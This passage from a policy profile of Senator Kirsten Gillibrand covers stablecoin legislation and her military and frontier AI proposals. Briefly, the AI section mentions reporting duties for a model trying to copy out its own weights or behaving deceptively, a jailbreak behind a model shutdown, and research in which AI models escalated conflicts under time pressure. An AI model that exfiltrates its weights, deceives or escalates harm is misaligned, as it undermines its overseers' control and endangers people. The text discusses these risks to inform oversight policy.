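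In April 2024 they set the rest aside and introduced a bill on stablecoins alone. It required full reserves, banned tokens that relied on an algorithm instead of real assets to hold their value, and let state-supervised trust companies issue up to $10 billion in stablecoins. Narrowing the subject was sensible because almost everyone agrees that a company promising to pay a dollar should have that dollar, while it is a hard legal question whether a given token is a security or a commodity.

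Gillibrand then joined Lummis and two other Republicans, Bill Hagerty of Tennessee and Tim Scott of South Carolina, in introducing the Guiding and Establishing National Innovation for U.S. Stablecoins (GENIUS) Act in February 2025. Hagerty introduced a replacement bill on May 1, and that version became law. BillTrack50 lists six sponsors for it, all Republicans, so Gillibrand was not a sponsor of the version that Congress passed.

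She still mattered to the outcome. Democrats blocked the replacement on May 8, and supporters had to win some of them over. Diehl's critical account, *Every Democrat Who Enabled Trump's Crypto Corruption*, lists Gillibrand among the 16 Democrats who voted eleven days later to take up a revised text. The Senate passed the bill by 68 votes to 30 in June and the House by 308 to 122 in July, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *GENIUS Act Enacted* (2025). President Trump signed it on July 18. Lummis has said the legislation would not have happened without Gillibrand. As an ally, she may be giving Gillibrand too much credit, but Republicans could not reach 60 votes alone, and Gillibrand had spent three years making the subject acceptable to Democrats.

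### How the law works

The *GENIUS Act* (2025) makes it illegal to issue a payment stablecoin in the United States without approval. Subsidiaries of insured banks and credit unions can apply, and so can other companies that a federal or state regulator approves. A public company whose main business is not finance, such as a large retailer or social network, generally also needs a unanimous vote from a committee of senior financial officials, as Gibson Dunn's *The GENIUS Act* explains. Foreign issuers can sell to Americans if they register and their home country has comparable rules.

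Issuers must hold at least one dollar of reserves for every dollar of stablecoins, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stablecoin Legislation* (2026). The permitted assets are mainly cash, bank deposits, Treasury debt maturing within 93 days, and funds or overnight loans backed by similar assets. Issuers cannot hold corporate bonds or bitcoin as reserves.

Each issuer must also publish its redemption policy and fees, and give at least seven days' notice before changing the fees. According to the law firm Katten, it must report every month how many tokens are outstanding and what its reserves contain, and an accounting firm must examine the report. If the issuer goes bankrupt, stablecoin holders have priority over its other creditors.

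Supervision depends on an issuer's type and size. A bank's federal regulator supervises its stablecoin subsidiary. Other issuers can choose a state regulator if they have no more than $10 billion of tokens outstanding and the state's rules are substantially similar to the federal ones. Above that amount, they must move to federal supervision or stop issuing new tokens, unless they get a waiver. The state option helps small companies and lets states such as New York keep their existing systems, but it gives issuers a reason to look for the most lenient state.

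The main rules take effect on January 18, 2027 at the latest, so nobody has yet seen them work under stress.

### Reserves under pressure

Suppose an issuer has 100 million one-dollar tokens outstanding. It keeps $15 million in a bank and $85 million in Treasury bills. Holders then return 30 million tokens. The issuer pays out the $15 million from the bank, sells $15 million of bills to pay the rest, and cancels the returned tokens. It now has 70 million tokens outstanding and $70 million in bills, so the remaining holders are no worse off.

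If the bills had lost 1 percent of their value before the redemptions began, the reserves would be worth $99.15 million, and after paying out $30 million the issuer would be $850,000 short. Its owners would have to cover the gap. The 93-day limit makes this unlikely, because interest rates would have to rise suddenly by about four percentage points to take 1 percent off a three-month bill.

A bank failure is the more serious danger. If the issuer's bank closed and the issuer couldn't reach the $15 million it held there, $85 million would be left to back 100 million tokens. Only holders who redeemed early could be sure of getting a full dollar, so everyone would have a reason to hurry. This nearly happened in March 2023. Circle, the issuer of the stablecoin USDC, had $3.3 billion at Silicon Valley Bank when it failed, and USDC traded below 90 cents until the government guaranteed the bank's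 deposits. The GENIUS Act would give holders first claim on whatever remained, but it would not replace the missing money. The monthly report would show how much the issuer had in banks, though not necessarily which ones.

### Objections and her replies

Consumer advocates wanted stronger protection. Stablecoins have no federal insurance, and the law has no clear equivalent of the rule that limits what bank customers lose to unauthorized electronic transfers. In a June 2025 floor speech reprinted in Congressional Digest, Gillibrand answered that top regulators under both parties had repeatedly asked Congress to regulate digital assets. Americans were already buying stablecoins under a patchwork of state rules, so a law with gaps was better than none. That is a good argument for passing a law, but it doesn't explain why the gaps were necessary.

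Banks worried instead that customers would move their savings into stablecoins, leaving banks with less to lend. The law addresses this mainly by barring issuers from paying interest. If its reserves earned 4 percent, the issuer in the example would make $4 million a year but could pay none of it to holders as interest. At an industry conference in March 2025, Gillibrand defended a ban, arguing that people who could earn interest on stablecoins would have less reason to use a local bank, and that local banks make mortgages.

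However, the ban is easy to get around because it applies only to issuers. An issuer can share its earnings with an exchange, which can then pay "rewards" to customers who keep stablecoins there. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, proposed an amendment, printed in the Congressional Record, that would have addressed part of the problem by extending the ban to issuers' affiliates, but the final law left it out. Gillibrand's point about mortgages applies equally to interest paid through an exchange, and the banks have the stronger argument on this issue.

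The most heated objection concerned President Trump, whose family is behind World Liberty Financial, a company with its own stablecoin. The GENIUS Act requires the president and members of Congress to report stablecoin holdings above $5,000, according to the Congressional Research Service, but it does not require the president to sell them. The Revolving Door Project's *In Trump 2.0, Kirsten Gillibrand trades resistance for capitulation* (2025) called the original bill "chock-full of giveaways to the crypto industry". In June 2026 Trump disclosed more than $1.4 billion in income from crypto ventures. Congress would probably have struggled to pass a tougher rule that Trump would sign, but the Democrats who voted for the act gave up some leverage and got very little on this point in return.

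Critics also question the influence of the industry's money. Grigera Naón (2025), in *Senator Gillibrand's Role in Stablecoin Regulation*, counted about $217,000 in donations to Gillibrand from people at prominent crypto firms in the 2024 election cycle. That is a small sum for a Senate race in New York, and she introduced her first bill with Lummis before that cycle began. Her post as chair of the party's Senate campaign committee raises a harder problem. Fairshake, the industry's main political fund, spent about $40 million in 2024 to defeat Sherrod Brown, who had supported her Data Protection Act and was skeptical of crypto. Axios' *Progressives scorch Gillibrand over crypto* (2026) reported that the fund had about $125 million on hand in July 2026. Anyone in charge of electing Democratic senators had a strong reason not to provoke Fairshake, whatever they thought of stablecoins.

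Dennis Kelleher, who runs the financial reform group Better Markets, accused Gillibrand of pushing for "the weakest possible law". *Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand Wants to Save Crypto* (Sledge, 2026) reports that she dismissed such criticism and argued that self-dealing by officials should not be allowed to ruin a chance to protect consumers. Three progressive groups went further in a letter to every Democratic Senate office, citing a relative's work in the industry and saying that her conduct undermined the party's case against Trump. The evidence is consistent with Gillibrand having believed in the legislation early and later gaining more reasons to support it, and it doesn't show that donations changed her position.

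### The wider market bill

The Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, or Clarity Act, would regulate the rest of the crypto market roughly as Gillibrand and Lummis proposed in 2022, including by dividing oversight between the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The House passed a version in July 2025. Senators disagreed mainly over how far to stop Trump and other officials from profiting from crypto.

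In May 2026 Gillibrand said the bill would not pass without an ethics provision (Gill, 2026). Eight days later two Democrats joined the Republicans on the Banking Committee to approve it, 15 to 9, without an ethics provision that satisfied most Democrats. The committee had already rejected, 13 to 11, an amendment to bar the president, vice president and members of Congress from owning crypto businesses (Coinspeaker, 2026).

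Gillibrand proposed banning elected officials and their spouses from issuing or sponsoring digital assets. The ban would cover the president's memecoin, a token that relies on Trump's name and has no purpose beyond speculation. But it would not cover officials' adult children, so Trump's sons could keep helping to run World Liberty Financial. Republicans released new ethics language in July that covered the president, but Roll Call's *Revised GOP crypto package doesn't assuage Democrats' concerns* (2026) reports that it did not win Democrats over.

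On September 15, a Senate motion to take up the bill got 49 of the 60 votes it needed. Gillibrand had privately urged Democrats to vote yes, and an aide said she wanted to have the debate on the floor. *Crypto Darling Gillibrand's 11th-Hour Flip-Flop Helps Block Trump Crypto Bill* (Sledge, 2026) reports that she then voted no with every other Democrat, and that her office did not immediately explain why. Four Republicans also opposed the motion. Before the vote, *White House makes closing argument on crypto bill* (Mueller, Everett and Wu, 2026) had reported that some Republicans might side with the banks.

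Her argument for starting the debate was reasonable, since senators could still have amended the bill and would have needed another 60 votes to end the debate. Once her colleagues had refused, her vote could not have saved the bill, and a yes would have left her, the head of the party's campaign committee, alone with the Republicans seven weeks before an election. Still, she had been willing to go ahead before the ethics dispute was settled, which is hard to reconcile with what she said in May. As Davis-Diver (2026) points out in *The Big Crypto Whiff*, the result also counts against the idea that the industry could simply buy the votes it needed.

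By mid-November the bill had not passed. *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over* (Daodu, 2026) reports that Lummis was arguing that it closed a loophole Democrats had complained about. The bill will lapse on January 3, 2027 unless both chambers agree on a text first. Lummis did not run for reelection and leaves the Senate that day, so Gillibrand will need a new Republican partner. She may also face a less friendly Banking Committee, whose senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, led the public campaign against the bill.

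## Human control and public rules for artificial intelligence

Gillibrand has a vote on the Armed Services Committee, which handles military AI, though she had none on the committees that handled her privacy and stablecoin bills. She made her main AI proposals in 2026, after a dispute over whether a supplier can limit how the military uses its product.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted its Pentagon contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons and bulk surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use", cut ties with Anthropic and within days announced a deal with OpenAI. OpenAI said its technical safeguards, existing law and its contract's wording made the same two uses impossible. But nobody had released the full contract, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon blacklisting Anthropic AI as 'supply chain risk' was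 retaliatory*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued.

Gillibrand criticized Hegseth's position on February 27 in *Gillibrand Statement On Secretary Hegseth's Rejection Of AI Guardrails* (2026). Her best argument, about the word "lawful", was that government lawyers had relied on secret readings of the law to justify military action abroad and could do the same with AI. Her claim that the Pentagon was seeking to deploy autonomous weapons and conduct mass surveillance was weaker, because refusing to rule something out in a contract doesn't prove a plan to do it. The refusal is still a good reason for Congress to ask whether such a plan exists.

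The statement is also her broadest on the risks of AI. She said that removing guardrails "guarantees a future of catastrophic harm", and that humans must stay in control in health care, law enforcement and finance as well as in war. "Guarantees" is too strong, since nobody can know that such harm would follow. She was mostly concerned about what officials might do with unreliable systems and few rules. She did not predict human extinction or call for a halt to AI development.

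In March she and five other Democratic senators wrote to six AI companies. Mark Warner of Virginia led the effort, according to Senator Warner's office (2026). *Gillibrand, Colleagues Press For Answers On AI Companies' Engagements With DOD* (2026), from her office, lists nine questions. The senators asked whether the companies had trained or tested models for lethal use without human oversight, whether their contracts required a person to supervise weapons, and when the companies would tell Congress about unlawful use.

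The senators also wrote that Congress was ultimately responsible for setting binding limits. They were right, because a contract protects the public only as long as the military needs that supplier. In May the Pentagon made agreements with eight other companies to put AI on its classified networks and left Anthropic out. The dispute was still unresolved in October, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026).

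### The Secure and Accountable Military AI Act

Gillibrand introduced her own limits in the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656) on June 2, 2026, without cosponsors. The bill would ban the military from using AI to select nuclear targets or to carry out a nuclear launch or detonation, and no official could waive the ban. It doesn't clearly cover AI that judges whether an incoming attack is real, which could influence a president's decision almost as much as the banned uses.

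The bill would bar the military from using AI to track Americans inside the United States, map their contacts, match their identities across databases, score them as threats or keep watchlists on them. The exceptions cover cybersecurity, specific and credible threats to military people or property, and people who consent. The bill would also bar using AI on purchased or leaked data mainly to get around legal limits on surveillance. These rules would apply to the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, but not to the FBI or the immigration agencies.

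An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. The bill would bar the military from developing, buying, fielding or using one, with a few exceptions. The most important is for weapons that defend a particular place or vehicle while an operator supervises. Another is for non-lethal systems, such as jammers, that act only on equipment. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets a person has chosen, would also remain legal.

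The bill sets a looser rule for what it calls high-consequence AI, which the military could use only with written approval from a senior official. This category includes software that recommends targets for lethal strikes, cyber operations with effects outside the military's own networks, and any autonomous weapons that the exceptions allow. An undersecretary of defense or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to confirm that each application had gone through realistic testing and legal review, kept logs and had clear shutdown procedures. The Pentagon would normally have to give Congress 15 days' notice, but in an emergency it could notify Congress up to 48 hours after deployment. It would also have to identify who was accountable for each application and give them the practical ability to stop it.

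Companies that supply frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the time, would have 72 hours to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The same limit would apply to foreign attempts at theft, tampering with training data, and attempts by a model to copy out its own weights. Companies would have seven days to report serious vulnerabilities and other worrying behavior by a model, such as deception. The defense secretary would decide which models count as frontier models, so a secretary who disliked the rule could apply it to very few.

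### An interceptor and a drone

For decades, Navy ships have carried guns that can detect an incoming missile and fire at it without waiting for an operator, though one can still step in. Because such a gun selects its own targets, it is an autonomous weapon under the bill. It would qualify for the local defense exception if it shot only at objects, protected a ship with people aboard, and operated within limits on place and time. The defense secretary would have to certify that it had passed legal review and testing, and notify Congress at least 30 days before fielding it. It would also need senior approval as high-consequence AI.

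That is a sensible result, but the drafting has problems. The same gun protecting an uncrewed ship far from any people would not qualify. The bill has no grace period for weapons already in service, so the Navy could be barred from firing the guns it relies on today until the secretary certified them. Taken literally, the bill also requires proof of completed testing before the military may develop an excepted weapon, which is impossible. A later draft could fix these problems without weakening the main rule.

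The bill would ban an offensive drone that searches enemy territory for military vehicles and attacks those it finds. Giving an operator an abort button would not make the drone legal, because the exception for supervised weapons covers only defense. If the operator picked out one tank and the drone then steered itself there, it would be semi-autonomous and legal. The bill also lets an operator choose a specific group of targets, but it is unclear whether every tank in a valley would count as one.

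The Pentagon could ask Congress to make an exception for the drone. It would have to explain why no weapon with a human choosing the targets could do the job, and its general counsel would have to certify that the drone complied with the laws of war. Congress would then have to pass a resolution naming the weapon and its mission, and the permission would expire after three years. A filibuster could not stop the resolution in the Senate, but the bill doesn't guarantee a vote in the House, so leaders there could block a request by not scheduling one.

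### The case for speed and other objections

On the day Gillibrand introduced the bill, President Trump issued an order urging the quick use of AI against threats of every kind, according to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI*. The Pentagon expects AI to help commanders combine information and make decisions in complex operations, according to a July 2026 letter from Senator Warren's office. Autonomous drones can also keep working when an enemy jams the radio link to their operators. If a rival had such drones and the United States did not, American troops could suffer as a result.

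These are serious objections to the ban on offensive weapons, especially since it covers development as well as use. They are much less convincing against requirements for testing, record-keeping and a named person in charge, which commanders need to trust the system. Speed can also be dangerous. Vincent cites research in which AI models acting as military decision-makers tended to escalate quickly under time pressure.

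Becca Wasser of Bloomberg Economics told Defense One that the bill partly turns long-standing norms into law. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons, and Gillibrand took several definitions from it. The directive doesn't ban offensive autonomous weapons, so her bill goes much further on that point. On June 5 Trump told the Pentagon to remove "unnecessary barriers" to AI and to update the directive within 90 days, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). An administration can rewrite a directive without Congress, which is the best argument for putting even familiar norms into law.

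Other critics, including González, think the bill is too weak. González told Responsible Statecraft that it was misleading to say the bill would prohibit the military's use of AI, since an undersecretary could approve high-consequence uses. One current undersecretary, Emil Michael, strongly favors military AI. The criticism is fair for cyber operations and targeting software, where the person approving a system might also be the one pushing to deploy it. It doesn't apply to nuclear launches or offensive autonomous weapons, which no Pentagon official could approve alone.

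Human approval also does not protect against bad information. Gillibrand has called for an investigation of a suspected American strike on a girls' school in Iran in February, including whether AI helped choose the target. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer put the death toll at 175 and cite the technology scholar Kevin Baker, who argues that a targeting program called Maven relied on old data from when the school was part of a military compound. If Baker is right, a person working from the same data could have made the same mistake, and better testing would have helped more than another person's approval.

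### What reached the defense bill

Gillibrand planned to offer parts of her bill as amendments to the NDAA for fiscal year 2027. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version on June 10. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) traces most of that version's AI text to a bill from two other Democrats, Jack Reed of Rhode Island and Chris Coons of Delaware. The committee also used much of a proposal by Mark Kelly of Arizona, whose separate amendment requires "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force.

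| | Gillibrand's bill | Senate committee's NDAA |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | No AI in selecting targets or carrying out a launch | No AI in the decision to launch or detonate, but no ban on AI targeting |
| Offensive autonomous weapons | A ban, unless Congress approves a specific system or category | Legal, with human supervision, testing and a way to stop them |
| Surveillance of Americans | Detailed limits | Less specific limits |
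| Incidents | AI suppliers report within 72 hours or 7 days | A central record of failures and near misses |

Her office's *Gillibrand Highlights Wins In FY2027 Defense Bill* (2026) says that the committee included her provisions to increase oversight of military AI. The committee left out her proposed bans on AI in nuclear targeting and on most autonomous weapons, and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous systems and AI. It is hard to tell how much of the remaining text is hers, because several Democrats proposed similar rules within a few months. She did not vote to send the bill to the full Senate, mainly because Republicans refused to cut its record spending.

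Even these milder rules are not yet law. The House passed its own version in July by 216 votes to 212. According to Legis1, Senate Democrats blocked debate on the bill that month because of the war with Iran, which Congress had not authorized, and a motion to proceed got only 50 of the 60 votes it needed. In late October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to add protections. By early December there was no sign of an agreed final text.

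Gillibrand has since found a Republican partner for her reporting rules, Jim Banks of Indiana. Their Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which Vincent described in October, keeps the 72-hour and 7-day deadlines and applies to AI companies with Pentagon deals worth at least $100 million, subject to some other conditions. These companies would have to disclose who has access to their models' weights and confirm at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate. The dollar threshold improves on the June bill because it should leave the defense secretary less room to exempt companies. Banks presents the bill as protection against spies and insiders, which probably makes it easier for Republicans to support than Gillibrand's limits on weapons.

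### Rules that companies can predict

Gillibrand's second main idea is that the government should restrict frontier models under public rules. She and four other Democratic senators sent the administration a letter, led by Gillibrand, which her office published on August 4 in *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). Their main example was the Commerce Department's June 12 order that Anthropic cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down worldwide within hours. The department lifted the last restrictions on June 30, after private negotiations.

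The senators accepted that the administration might have had real security concerns, but objected that it had not explained its standards and that the reason it eventually gave was a narrow "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. The administration could publish its general standards, the legal powers it relies on and a way to appeal, while keeping secret the details of any weakness the company has not yet fixed, which could help attackers.

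The senators also worried that unpredictable rules would push customers toward Chinese models, which might look "cheaper, easier to access, and more predictable to deploy". This is plausible for a business that had built a product on Fable 5 and suddenly lost access to it. But an interruption of less than three weeks is weak evidence of lasting harm, and the letter included no figures on customers who had switched. With so little evidence, the senators reasonably asked for the administration's own assessment.

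The letter also goes further than Gillibrand's earlier statements on the risks from AI itself. The senators supported action against misuse by criminals and foreign adversaries and against misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. They cited a recent security incident during an AI company's internal testing and said the government could not be passive. They did not specify who should test models, what would count as too dangerous, or whether a company should need permission before releasing a model.

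By December other members of Congress had proposed detailed answers. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act, from Adam Schiff of California, would require approval before release. Schiff worked with Gillibrand on the August letter and signed it, and a licensing law could provide the stable process requested there. But her work on the letter doesn't commit her to his bill, and she does not appear to have taken a public position on any of the three.

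### Scams, Medicare and companion chatbots

Outside the military, Gillibrand earlier proposed addressing harmful algorithms through a data protection agency with power to inspect them. Her recent work targets particular uses of AI. As the senior Democrat on the Aging Committee, she held a hearing on July 29 with its Republican chairman, Rick Scott of Florida, on scams that use cloned voices, forged images and convincing messages. According to her office's *Gillibrand Cracks Down On AI Scams Against Seniors* (2026), older Americans lost nearly $8 billion to scammers in 2025, up 59 percent from the year before. AI-related scams accounted for more than $350 million of those losses.

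By those figures, AI accounted for only about 4 percent of the losses. The true share is probably higher, because many victims can't tell whether a caller's voice or a document was fake. But most of the money may still go to scams that would work without AI, so the government also needs better ways to stop suspicious payments and catch the people who receive them. The committee's report on the subject covered how AI can help detect scams.

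On the day of the hearing, Gillibrand and Kelly wrote to nine companies about chatbot companions, AI products that people talk to as they would to a friend. The senators asked about safety tests, protections for older people, disabled people and people in crisis, and how companies track harms such as hospitalizations, financial losses and deaths. They also asked whether independent researchers could get data, which may be the most useful request because companies have a reason to undercount harms linked to their own products. The companies were not obliged to answer any of these questions.

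Gillibrand also wants to end a Medicare pilot that uses AI to help review whether the program should pay for certain treatments, including some skin substitutes, nerve stimulators and knee operations. The pilot began in six states in January 2026 and is due to run through 2031. *Gillibrand calls for ending AI-assisted Medicare pilot* (2026), from the news site FingerLakes1, reports that in July Senate Republicans blocked her resolution against it. In October she again urged an end to the pilot and said AI should not make "the final call" on medical care.

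The agency that runs Medicare replies that licensed clinicians make every recommendation not to pay, and that the pilot excludes emergencies and leaves coverage rules unchanged. So her description of who decides doesn't match the official rules. Her objection to the payments is stronger, because the companies running the reviews receive a share of the spending they prevent, which gives them a reason to deny care even if a clinician signs each decision. The agency says it adjusts the payments for performance, which may reduce that incentive but does not remove it.

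Gillibrand also cited reports that patients were receiving fewer of the services under review, but gave no figures. The pilot is meant to reduce the use of these services, so a fall alone can't show whether patients are losing care they need. Better evidence would include how many denials doctors successfully challenge and what happens to patients who go without treatment. It would also help to know how long clinicians spend on each case and how often they overrule the software.

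Gillibrand cosponsors legislation to ban AI companion bots for children, according to *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026). Unlike parental controls, a ban would protect children whose parents don't know what they are using. Enforcing the ban would require companies to work out which users are children, and the most reliable checks involve identity documents or face scans. Unless the law strictly limited what companies could keep, they could end up holding more of the sensitive data that Gillibrand's privacy bill was meant to control.
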